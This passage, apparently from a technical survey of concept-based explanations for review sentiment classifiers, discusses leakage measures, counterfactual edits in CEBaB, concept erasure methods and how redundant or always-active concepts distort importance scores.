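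ConRAT was also tested for overlap with passages marked by sentiment, using Amazon reviews of electronics that list "pros" and "cons". With two concepts, it had an F1 of 24.6% for the passages that supported the label and 6.5% for those that opposed it. Starting with six concepts and keeping the two most dissimilar raised the scores to 36.6% and 23.6%. This test has the reverse limitation, because a list of pros can mix praise of the battery with praise of the screen. Recognising an aspect-sentiment concept requires marks for both aspect and opinion. In Beer, this could be approximated by comparing a concept's activation on aroma passages from reviews with high and low aroma ratings, then repeating the comparison among reviews with the same taste rating.

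### Leakage in models with labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from human labels. It first predicts a value for each concept, such as "the diner liked the food", and then predicts the overall label from those values. Each concept has a name from the start, but the name can still be wrong. The human label is yes or no, but the predicted value is often a probability, and the difference between 0.93 and 0.71 can carry information about the service. The predicted concept then contains information that its true value does not, which is called leakage.

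Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures. With cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the predicted value and y for the label, concepts-task leakage is extra information about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Interconcept leakage is extra information that two predicted concepts share:

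ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the second term accounts for real correlations between opinions. Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a model's score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

In a review classifier, y is usually overall sentiment. Concepts-task leakage therefore means that a concept reveals more about overall sentiment than the opinion it is named after could. If several concepts absorb the same general approval, they also become more alike, which raises interconcept leakage. The artificial population illustrates both effects, with overall sentiment (+1, 0 or −1) as the label:

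| Predicted "food" | Predicted "service" | Average CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | S | 0 | 0 |
| (F + S)/2 | S | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| (F + S)/2 | (F + S)/2 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| S | F | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has swapped the two concepts, so both names are wrong. Neither measure detects this, because food and service are equally informative about the label and swapping them doesn't change how much information they share. Comparing each concept prediction with its own label would expose the error, since each concept is right in only 80% of reviews. Leakage scores can therefore supplement concept accuracy but not replace it.

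High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classify pictures of simple 3D shapes, both with concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model lost no accuracy, but the other fell 67 percentage points below what its label predictor could achieve when trained on true values. The second model had been using information in the exact concept probabilities. The two leakage measures distinguished the models.

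Across eight datasets, the correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.41 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. The data were artificial tables, artificial images and photographs of birds and skin lesions, with no text. Parisini and colleagues tested each of the three artificial datasets in two versions, and both correlations were weaker in the version with more closely related concepts. Opinions of different aspects are also closely related, so the measures may work less well on reviews.

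Parisini and colleagues also checked the scores on models that should have no leakage, because they learn the concepts and the label separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Neither measure differed significantly from zero for any of these models. Their criterion for leakage compares two models, so it gives no threshold for judging a single model. Averaging over many concepts can hide leakage in one of them, and random errors in a concept's predictions lower its mutual information with everything, which can mask leakage. In a concept embedding model, the label depends on a vector for each concept instead of a single probability. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage could disappear from the probabilities while persisting in the vectors. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also applies the two measures to animal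 images, to check that training models to predict concepts differently from one another doesn't increase leakage.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. If the true values of the four CEBaB opinions allowed 85% accuracy and a model reached 90% using its predicted opinions, its leakage would be 5 percentage points. Debole and colleagues start with the concepts least correlated with the label and compare how well the label can be predicted from the concepts' predicted values and from their true values. For restaurants, noise might be such a concept. If a model's noise predictions are much better predictors of the star rating than human noise labels are, they probably reflect general approval.

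Missing concept labels, as well as general sentiment, can cause high leakage. CEBaB has no label for price, so a classifier with only its four aspects can represent "good value" only through those aspects. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that their models needed, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. They advise that this kind of model is not suited to a task without a sufficient set of labelled concepts.

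Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) disagrees in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that real concept sets are almost always incomplete, that some leakage is often necessary for accuracy, and that models can still respond properly to human corrections if they are trained for it. On this view, a high leakage score doesn't prove that a model is defective. The argument is persuasive for a classifier meant to predict ratings and accept corrections. But if the concept named "food" also contains approval of the price, it isn't an aspect-sentiment concept for food, even if the extra information is useful.

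## Changing one aspect of a review and watching the concepts

Labelled data can separate food from service only through mixed reviews, which make up 20% of the artificial population. If they made up 1%, a sample of 1,000 reviews would contain about ten, and anything odd those ten had in common, such as sarcasm, could determine the result of a regression on the aspect labels. With no mixed reviews, more labelled data of the same kind wouldn't help separate the two aspects.

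A counterfactual edit supplies the missing reviews. Someone takes a review that praises both the food and the service, turns the remark about the food into a complaint and leaves the rest alone. The analyst runs both versions through the classifier and computes the change in the concept's activation:

Δa = a(edited review) − a(original review)

This edit changes the food concept F by −2 and the general concept (F + S)/2 by −1. If the editor criticises the service instead, the changes are 0 and −1. The restaurant and the writer's habits are the same in both versions, so they cancel out.

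### What each kind of concept should do

The table starts from a review that praises both aspects. An opinion is coded as 0 if the editor deleted the remark that expressed it.

| Concept | Food praised → criticised | Food remark deleted | Service praised → criticised | Service remark deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food is under discussion | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion of the food, F | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
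| Praise of the food (1 or 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| General sentiment, (F + S)/2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Mostly food, 0.9F + 0.1S | −1.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

An aspect-topic concept changes in one column, and an aspect-sentiment concept changes in the two columns for its own aspect. A general-sentiment concept changes in all four columns, by the same amount for either aspect. Deleting the food remark can't distinguish the topic of food from praise of food, since both concepts fall by 1. Turning the praise into criticism can distinguish them, because the topic concept stays the same.

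The effect of a change also depends on the starting review. The previous section described a concept that is active when the two opinions disagree. Making the food worse raises this concept by 1 if the review praised everything, but lowers it by 1 if the service was already bad. These changes average to 0 over equal numbers of both kinds of review, so it is safer to report them separately.

Real reviews also contain verdicts on the whole visit, such as "we loved it", which stay the same when only the remarks about food are edited. A concept that responds mainly to these verdicts would hardly change under any of the edits in the table. Reversing the verdict while keeping every remark about an aspect would reveal such a concept.

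### How people edited the CEBaB reviews

CEBaB contains restaurant reviews edited in this way. Abraham and colleagues asked each crowdworker to make the opinion of one aspect positive, make it negative or hide it, and to write the review that the diner would have written if only that aspect had been different. In 99% of cases, the majority label from the five annotators matched the requested change.

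Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ on only one aspect. The food label changes between negative and positive in 898 pairs, the service label in 851, the ambiance label in 947 and the noise label in 1,145. If each activation has random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average change over the 898 food pairs has a standard error of about 0.05. The sample of 100 reviews in the previous section gave a standard error of 0.45.

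The two reviews in a pair may have the same labels on the other three aspects even if their wording differs. The share of characters that workers changed peaks at about 0.28 and 0.77, so they often rewrote most of the review. One pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved". Most annotators read the first as criticism of the ambiance and saw no opinion of the ambiance in the second, so this counts as an edit to ambiance. But the worker reversed the verdict on the whole visit, and the rating goes from one star to five. An analyst should read a sample of pairs before trusting the averages.

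Editors also differ. In 176 cases, two of them edited the same review towards the same goal, and most of the resulting ratings were within one star of each other.

### The effect of an aspect on the predicted rating

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to measure effects on the classifier's output. For a review x and its edited version x̃, the individual causal concept effect is

ICaCE = f(x̃) − f(x)

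where f gives the probabilities of the five star ratings. If an edit changes them from (0, 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0), the effect is (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, −0.5, −0.3). The causal concept effect, CaCE, is the average over all pairs with the same change of label.

The next table shows average effects in stars, for the ratings that people gave and for those that a BERT classifier predicted.

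| Aspect | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the effects on BERT and on people as well aligned. When an aspect changes from negative to positive, the aspects rank in the same order by size of effect, but BERT's response to service is 45% larger than people's. BERT may treat rude service as a sign that the diner disliked other things too, though the two averages may also come from different sets of pairs.

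For both people and BERT, hiding a complaint usually raises the rating by more than hiding praise lowers it. A concept that tracks the output closely may therefore respond more to complaints than to praise, unlike the ideal F. These figures don't show which concept inside BERT accounts for the effect, so an analyst has to measure a concept's activation instead of f on the same pairs.

### How well explanation methods predicted the effects

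An explanation method should be able to estimate the effect of an edit without seeing the edited text. Abraham and colleagues compared six methods with a simple baseline, Approx, on the BERT classifier. They scored each estimate against the measured effect by Euclidean distance, cosine distance and difference in size. Cosine distance compares only direction, and is 0 when the two effects point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

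| Method | How it estimates the effect | Euclidean | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Uses another review whose predicted aspect labels match those of the edited one | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the classifier's output from aspect labels by logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Subtracts the average output for the old label from that for the new | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
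| INLP | Erases the aspect from the activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model whose activations lack the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Uses the derivative along a concept activation vector | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Gives each concept vector its Shapley credit | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | Subtracts one random set of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

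Approx is best on size and close to the best on direction, although it only finds a different review with similar labels. S-Learner, which is also simple, has the lowest Euclidean error, and had the lowest for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM as well. Both have an advantage because they are given the edit's target label and use predicted labels for the other aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP use neither kind of label.

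TCAV's poor result is weaker evidence against concept activation vectors than it seems. Its vectors separated reviews with an opinion of the aspect, good or bad, from reviews with none, so they are closer to aspect-topic than to aspect-sentiment vectors. TCAV also doesn't take the direction of the edit into account, so it gives similar estimates for good-to-bad and bad-to-good edits, whose true effects are opposite. This alone would make its cosine distance average about 1. A vector separating praise of the food from criticism of it might have done better.

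The Euclidean errors are large for every method. TCAV's figures suggest its estimates were close to zero, so predicting no effect for any edit would probably score about 0.8. Only S-Learner is clearly better than that.

### Edits written by language models

Human edits are expensive, and CEBaB covers only four aspects of restaurants. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a CEBaB review and keep the others fixed. They used the edits to explain five classifiers, from DistilBERT to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and compared the estimated effects with those from human edits.

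| Source of the comparison text | Average error |
|---|---|
| T5, a smaller model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT with no examples | 0.32 |
| Their best method for finding a similar review | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.58 |
| A random review with the target label | 0.66 |

Averaging over ten texts instead of one lowered the error for every source, to 0.24 for T5 and 0.49 for Approx.

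Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, question what this success means. Human editors and language models both make small changes to an existing text, so a model can score well on CEBaB by imitating the editors. T5 did best after training on human edits, which fits this view. Toker and colleagues built three datasets in which they knew exactly how each text was produced: interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and personal statements for job applications. Equations set the values of the concepts, and GPT-4o wrote a text from those values, an invented persona and a template. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one concept, recalculated every concept that depended on it and had GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

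On these datasets, edits by a language model had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for Approx. The best method, with an error of 0.34, picked the most similar text according to an encoder trained on the same task.

These results are a reason not to treat human edits as the truth, but they partly concern a different question. In the job applications, changing the applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, and the measured effect includes those changes. To test whether a concept follows food rather than service, an analyst needs to keep the service the same, even if restaurants with bad food tend to have bad service. A small edit is suitable for this test if it changes only the food.

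When language models edit one aspect of a review, they sometimes change others too. Gat and colleagues give "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" as an example of a wrong edit, because it drops the original's praise of the decor. When they collected edits to train their matching method, they used a separate predictor for each aspect and discarded edits that had changed another aspect's predicted label. This kind of filter can fail if the predictors rely on overall sentiment. When an edit makes the food worse, such a predictor may wrongly label the service as worse too, and the filter would discard a good edit. Human labels for a sample of edits would show how often this happens.

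Rewriting a review to change one aspect also changes its style. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying models that score chatbot responses, corrects for this with a second rewrite that reverses the first. Suppose a language model makes every text more fluent, and fluency raises the activation of a food-opinion concept by 0.3. The activation is 1 for the original review, −0.7 for the rewrite that criticises the food, and 1.3 for the rewrite back to praise. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a change of −1.7. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct change of −2, because both include the added fluency.

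The correction works only if both rewrites change the style in the same way. If the model describes the waiter as rude whenever it makes the food worse, then as polite again when it restores the food, the comparison still mixes food with service. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem with a method for reversing the opinion of one aspect while preserving the rest. It uses MAMS as one of its datasets because sentences there can express opposite opinions of different aspects, which makes unwanted changes easier to notice.

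Estimates from only a few edits are imprecise, even when the edits are clean. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which uses a language model to write counterfactual questions, reports each concept's effect with a 90% credible interval. Reporting such intervals would also help with reviews, especially for aspects that writers seldom mention, such as noise.

### Erasing a direction from the activations

Editing a review shows what a concept responds to, but not whether the classifier's prediction depends on it. An analyst can test that by changing the activations instead of the text. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* combines the two approaches by training a second network, the proxy, to imitate the classifier, so that changing the proxy's activations simulates an edit. Gat and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that every classifier needs its own proxy.

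Linear erasure works on the classifier itself. Its basic step removes the part of the activations h that lies along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict a property, then removes the activations' component along the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It repeats these steps until a linear classifier can no longer predict the property, which took four or five rounds in the CEBaB experiments. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can use the activations to predict a property if and only if every class has the same average activations. Its method makes these averages equal in one calculation while changing the activations as little as possible.

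To test a concept called "good food", we could erase overall sentiment, then check whether the concept still predicts the opinion of the food and whether changing it still affects the output. If it does both, the classifier probably uses something more specific than general approval. If the concept still predicts the opinion of the food but no longer affects the output, its influence may have passed through general sentiment. If it no longer predicts that opinion, the concept may have been just general sentiment.

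However, an ideal food concept can also do badly on this test. Take the network from an earlier section with activations h = (F, S) and score (F + S)/2. The direction of overall sentiment is (1, 1)/√2, and removing it gives

h′ = ((F − S)/2, (S − F)/2)

After erasure, the score is 0 for every review. The food concept has become (F − S)/2, and its correlation with the opinion of the food has dropped from 1 to 0.447. It now rises by 1 when a review that praises the food and the service is edited to criticise the service, although it didn't respond to service before erasure. The edits should therefore be tested on the unaltered classifier.

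The loss follows from the correlation between the aspects. In the artificial population, overall sentiment has a correlation of 0.894 with the opinion of the food, so it accounts for 80% (0.894²) of the variance in that opinion. Anything uncorrelated with overall sentiment can have a correlation of at most √0.2 = 0.447 with the opinion of the food. If opinions of food and service were independent, the limit would be 0.707.

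Erasing one aspect instead doesn't avoid the problem. Using LEACE to erase the food opinion from (F, S) gives (0, S − 0.6F). The service concept has to change because an unchanged S would still predict F correctly in 80% of reviews. After the erasure, the service concept's correlation with the service opinion falls to 0.8.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tries to keep information relevant to the task while still preventing every linear classifier from recovering the erased property. Earlier attempts to save useful information let a linear classifier recover some of that property. The newer method could reduce unnecessary damage in a network with many activations, but it can't beat the limit of 0.447. In the 80% of artificial reviews where the opinions agree, both entries of h′ are 0, so no rescaling can recover whether the diner liked the food.

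*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) explains that erasing a property may also remove other information held in the same dimensions, and recommends checking how much of that information survives. For reviews, this could mean testing whether the remaining activations still predict each aspect in mixed reviews.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds two controls. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes it, the analyst checks that the model contains the information, removes it, and compares the drop in performance with the drop after removing the same amount of random information. Adding the information back should then return performance to near its original level. The paper argues for replacing INLP with mean projection or LEACE because INLP's repeated projections remove the target less precisely.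 The random control still can't show whether the erased concept was food or general sentiment, since erasing either would hurt a review classifier more than erasing something random.

Erasure can also remove too little. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can recover a property after linear erasure. In the example above, h′ is (0, 0) when the opinions agree and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when they don't, so a simple nonlinear rule can pick out every review with an overall sentiment of 0. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a classifier with more than two labels can reveal an erased property through its predictions even if its last layer is linear. This is relevant to classifiers that predict five-star ratings. A concept that survives erasure may therefore still partly reflect general sentiment.

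Erasure has a mixed record at estimating effects. INLP predicted the direction of CEBaB's effects as well as any method but predicted their size poorly. On the medical posts of Toker and colleagues, LEACE had an error of 0.65, compared with 0.67 for edits by a language model and 0.36 for the best matching method, though LEACE was tested on fewer classifiers.

If general sentiment has its own unit, a narrower intervention is to hold that unit fixed while editing the review. Suppose the activations are (F, S, O), where O is overall sentiment, and the score is 0.25F + 0.25S + 0.5O. Changing the food from good to bad lowers the score by 1. If we repeat the edit with O held fixed, the score falls by 0.5, so half of the effect of food passes through the general concept and half bypasses it. Holding O fixed leaves the food concept intact, whereas erasing all linear information about overall sentiment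 would have damaged it.

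## Redundant concepts and concepts active on almost every review

An explanation usually lists several concepts, and the list can mislead even if every concept is named correctly. Redundant concepts respond to the same evidence in the same reviews, so each can look less important than the evidence they share. If a concept is active on almost every review, its presence reveals little about any one of them. General sentiment is prone to both problems because a classifier that predicts overall ratings can use it in every review.

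### Credit divided among copies

Suppose general sentiment accounts for 0.60 of the credit for a classifier's predictions, the opinion of the food for 0.25 and the opinion of the service for 0.15, and these contributions are additive. If a method extracts five identical sentiment concepts, the first copy added to the set contributes the full 0.60 and the other four add nothing. A Shapley value is a concept's average gain over all orders of adding the concepts. Each copy comes before the other four in a fifth of those orders, so its Shapley value is 0.12.

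| Concept | Credit with one sentiment concept | Credit with five copies |
|---|---|---|
| General sentiment | 0.60 | 0.12 each |
| Opinion of the food | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Opinion of the service | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each copy of the general-approval concept now ranks below both the food and service concepts. An analyst who reads only the top two concepts would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on food and service, when it depends mostly on general approval.

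Copies can also reduce the credit that other concepts get. In the ConceptSHAP example from an earlier section, concept 1 had a completeness of 0.6 alone, concept 2 had 0.5 and both together had 0.9, so their credits were 0.5 and 0.4. If we add an exact copy of concept 1, each copy gets 0.27 and concept 2 gets 0.37. Concept 2 now ranks first instead of last, although its credit has fallen. Together the copies get 0.53, slightly more than the original's 0.5. *What makes you unique?* (2021), a paper on which variables best identify a person in a dataset, derives the general formula for this shift.

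Shapley values can also give credit to a concept that adds nothing to the others. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds no information, but it still gets 1/3 out of a total of 3 because it helps in the orders where it comes first. For reviews, the chain could run from the opinion of the food through general approval to the predicted rating. A food concept would then get credit even if the classifier used only general approval.

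Redundant features can still rank high. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide up the information that features share, without any label to predict. In its example, the three highest values all go to correlated features from the same group. The method corrects for this by choosing features one at a time and discarding any that share too much information with those already chosen. An analyst could shorten a list of concepts in the same way.

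COCKATIEL's importance measure, the total Sobol index, penalises copies more heavily than Shapley values do. As before, an output of Y = 2M₁ + M₂ gives indices of 0.8 and 0.2, but M₁ is now the random factor for general sentiment and M₂ the one for food. The factorisation could split the sentiment pattern into five copies, each with a fifth of the activation, and fit the data equally well. Each copy would then have its own random factor and contribute 0.4 times that factor to the output. The random changes partly cancel out, so each copy has an index of 0.09, and the index for food rises to 0.56. Even the sum over the five copies is only 0.44. (Exact copies are unlikely in practice, because the factorisation can usually reduce its error by using a spare component for something else. Near-copies are more plausible.)

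Treating the copies as a single concept solves the problem in both cases. In the first, the copies then join the set together and get the full 0.60, and in the second they share one random factor and have an index of 0.8.

### Weights and removal

Duplicate concepts also make the weights of a concept bottleneck model impossible to interpret. Suppose two concepts both have activation a = +1 on every favourable review and a = −1 on every unfavourable one, and the model predicts "positive" when the score is above 0. Each review then gets the same score under all three sets of weights below.

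| Weights of the two copies | Score | Score without copy 1 | Score without copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2a | a | a |
| (2, 0) | 2a | 0 | 2a |
| (3, −1) | 2a | −a | 3a |

With weights of (3, −1), an analyst could read copy 2 as evidence against a favourable rating, although it is identical to copy 1. A measure based on absolute weights, like that of Sun and colleagues, would also give the pair twice the total importance it has in the other two rows.

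All three fit the data equally well, though weight decay would favour (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that it should be impossible to estimate the importance of one variable among perfectly correlated ones, and that the confidence interval should be infinitely wide.

Removing a concept gives equally varied results. With weights of (1, 1), removing either copy halves the score but leaves every prediction the same, so neither copy seems to matter. With (3, −1), removing copy 1 reverses every prediction. If we retrain the model after removing a copy, it can always use the other instead. *Feature Importance* (2023) considers a score of zero correct in that case, because the model can do without the variable. But zero is misleading if we want to know whether the model relies on the information the two variables share.

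Something similar may have happened when Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) applied ConceptSHAP to seven classifiers of IMDB film reviews in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. For three of the classifiers (DeBERTa-v3, Pythia-410M and GPT-J), removing one concept changed 0.00% of predictions on average, although the full set of concepts reproduced more than 99% of predictions. The concepts may be copies of each other, or each may make a separate contribution too small to change the label. Measuring the change in predicted probability would be more sensitive than counting changed labels, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

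Removing concepts in groups gives better evidence. In tests of Pythia-1B on news articles, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each concept to the class in which it was relatively most active, then removed the most active 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of each class's concepts. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, accuracy fell little at first. With their own method, it fell more steadily, but the total drop was about the same for both once all of a class's concepts were removed. They attribute the difference to correlated concepts in the ordinary autoencoder. We would expect a late drop like this if the concepts were copies, because the classifier loses the information only when the last copy is removed.

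### Three measures of redundancy

An analyst must find the copies of a concept before pooling them. The usual measures of redundancy are the cosine similarity between two concepts' directions, the correlation between their activations across reviews, and the share of concepts in a set that have different meanings.

The first two can differ completely. In the table, h is what the classifier's activations contain. For the artificial population, F is the opinion of the food, S is the opinion of the service and O is overall sentiment.

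| Pair of concepts | h | Directions | Cosine | Correlation | Same evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and service | (F, S) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | No |
| Food and overall sentiment | (F, S) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.89 | Partly |
| Overall sentiment, stored twice | (O, O) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Praise and criticism of the food, each with a large constant | (1, F) | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | −1 | Yes, but with opposite responses |

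Cosine similarity depends only on the directions. It misses the stored copy because the two units are at right angles, even though they always have the same value. It also makes the last pair look alike because their directions share a large component along an activation that never changes.

Two concepts can correlate because they are duplicates or because reviewers' opinions of two different aspects tend to agree. The food and service concepts correlate at 0.6 only because diners tend to like both or neither. Counterfactual edits can separate these cases, because editing a review's remark about the food changes duplicate food concepts equally but leaves the service concept unchanged. The 898 edit pairs in CEBaB that reverse the opinion of the food would therefore be better for comparing concepts than the same number of unrelated reviews.

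The third measure depends on names. Two copies of a concept can get different names, such as "tasty food" and "pleasant evening", if their top examples happen to differ. Two concepts that respond to different evidence may both be named "positive experience". *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses a version that doesn't need a judge. It groups a vocabulary of concept words into 120 clusters, mostly of synonyms and related words, and counts how many clusters the 25 most active concepts for a class belong to. The median was 16, falling to 9 without the component that controls how much each concept contributes. This count reveals synonyms, but not whether the concepts behave as their names suggest.

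Other definitions depend on how concepts relate to the labels. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare the average use of concepts for different labels, because a text classifier may rely on the same few concepts for many labels. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls a concept redundant if it supports no label, or if another concept supports the same labels to nearly the same degree and contributes more in total.

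That rule makes sense for telling apart 200 species of bird, where few concepts support exactly the same species, but it would work badly for a classifier with only the labels "positive" and "negative". "Good food" and "good service" both support only "positive", so if their contributions were similar, the rule would delete one.

### Distinct concepts in a comparison of three methods

In 2025, Sun and colleagues compared several methods on RoBERTa, with 20 concepts each. The methods included COCKATIEL, ConceptSHAP and ProtoTEx, a 2022 classifier that explains its predictions through prototypes, each representing a cluster of training texts. For these three, GPT-4o summarised each concept from its five most representative examples, or reported that the examples had nothing in common. In the table, "clear" is the share of concepts with an identifiable meaning, and "distinct" is the share that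 a language model judged to be unique.

| Dataset | COCKATIEL: clear | COCKATIEL: distinct | ConceptSHAP: clear | ConceptSHAP: distinct | ProtoTEx: clear | ProtoTEx: distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Beer | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Hotel | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

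Sun and colleagues note that a method's distinctiveness score can fall because fewer of its concepts have a clear meaning, as well as because it produced copies. ConceptSHAP's score of 0.30 on CEBaB represents 6 distinct concepts out of 20, but only 5 of the 20 had a clear meaning, so all 5 could be different. On Beer, 7 concepts had a clear meaning but only 3 of the 20 were distinct, so at least 4 of the 7 repeated another. The gap between clear and distinct concepts was widest on a set of real and fake news from Twitter, where ConceptSHAP had 16 clear concepts and 6 distinct ones.

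On all seven datasets, the number of distinct concepts for these methods is at most one more than the number of clear ones. This would happen if the judge counted all the unclear concepts as one. If so, COCKATIEL's clear concepts on Beer, Hotel and IMDB were all distinct, and its low score on IMDB comes entirely from unclear concepts. On CEBaB, at least 2 of its 10 clear concepts were repeats.

These figures are rough. With 20 concepts, each concept changes a score by 0.05. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate the language model's summaries for their own method, and average agreement ranged from 4.14 to 4.63 out of 5. They report no similar check on its judgements of uniqueness. The language model also can't detect duplicate concepts that have different names. If five general-sentiment concepts in a beer classifier had top examples about different styles of beer, the model could count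 all five as distinct.

### How much an activation reveals

A concept's activation rate is the share of texts in which it is active. If the rate is p, then whether the concept is on or off carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information about anything else, including the label.

| Activation rate | Information on average (bits) | Information when active (bits) | Information when inactive (bits) |
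|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 5.64 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 5.64 | 0.03 |

A concept active in 98% of reviews carries as much information on average as one active in 2%, but it is less useful in an explanation. Explanations usually list the active concepts, and listing the common concept distinguishes a review from only 2% of the others, while listing the rare one distinguishes it from 98%.

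A concept with the same activation on every review cannot explain why the reviews' scores differ. If its activation is always 3 and its weight is 1, it adds 3 to every score, just as raising the intercept (the constant term in the score) by 3 would. Removal tests can still make the concept look essential, because setting its activation to zero lowers every score by 3, which might make every prediction negative. Setting the activation to its average instead would change nothing, so comparing the two results reveals a concept that acts only as a constant.

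An always-active concept can still vary in strength. Suppose a concept labelled "general approval" has activation 3 + O, where O is overall sentiment. Its value is 4 for reviews that praise both the food and the service, 3 for mixed reviews and 2 for reviews that criticise both. It is active on every review, so knowing that it is active gives no information, but its value determines overall sentiment exactly and carries 1.52 bits of information. A classifier could base every prediction on it. An explanation that lists only active concepts would include "general approval" for both a delighted diner and a furious one. Adding the values 4 and 2 would show that one diner was more pleased than the other, but would not show why.

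How often a concept is active also depends on how the method represents it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined units that are active unusually often in sparse autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Gemma. Most of these units, especially those active more than 30% of the time, came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represented a single line. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces these pairs to the rule that activations can't be negative, which also makes COCKATIEL represent praise and criticism separately. The pairs disappear when the autoencoder allows negative activations.

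Overall sentiment in the artificial population would split in the same way. A method without negative activations could represent it as "approval", active in the 40% of reviews that praise both aspects, and "disapproval", active in the 40% that criticise both. Neither rate looks suspicious, but together the two concepts are equivalent to one general-sentiment concept active in 80% of reviews. Their directions have a cosine similarity of −1, so an analyst who searches only for high positive similarities would miss the pair.

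### Where to set the threshold

Activations are rarely exactly zero, so a concept's activation rate depends on the threshold for counting it as active. The rule used with COCKATIEL counts a concept as present if its activation is in the top 10% of its values. This gives every concept a rate of about 10%, so the rule can't show that a concept is always active, and it marks common topics as absent from many texts that discuss them. In CEBaB, about 81% of the texts with a food label express an opinion on food. The rule would mark even a perfect food-topic concept as present in at most an eighth of the texts that express such an opinion.

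A high threshold has some justification. Goldberg and colleagues compared the activations of tokens that people had labelled with a concept with those of unrelated tokens. In a test on images with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, only about 40% of the labelled tokens had activations above the 98th percentile for unrelated tokens, even at the best layer. Detection in both images and text got worse when they included activations outside the top 5–10% for labelled tokens.

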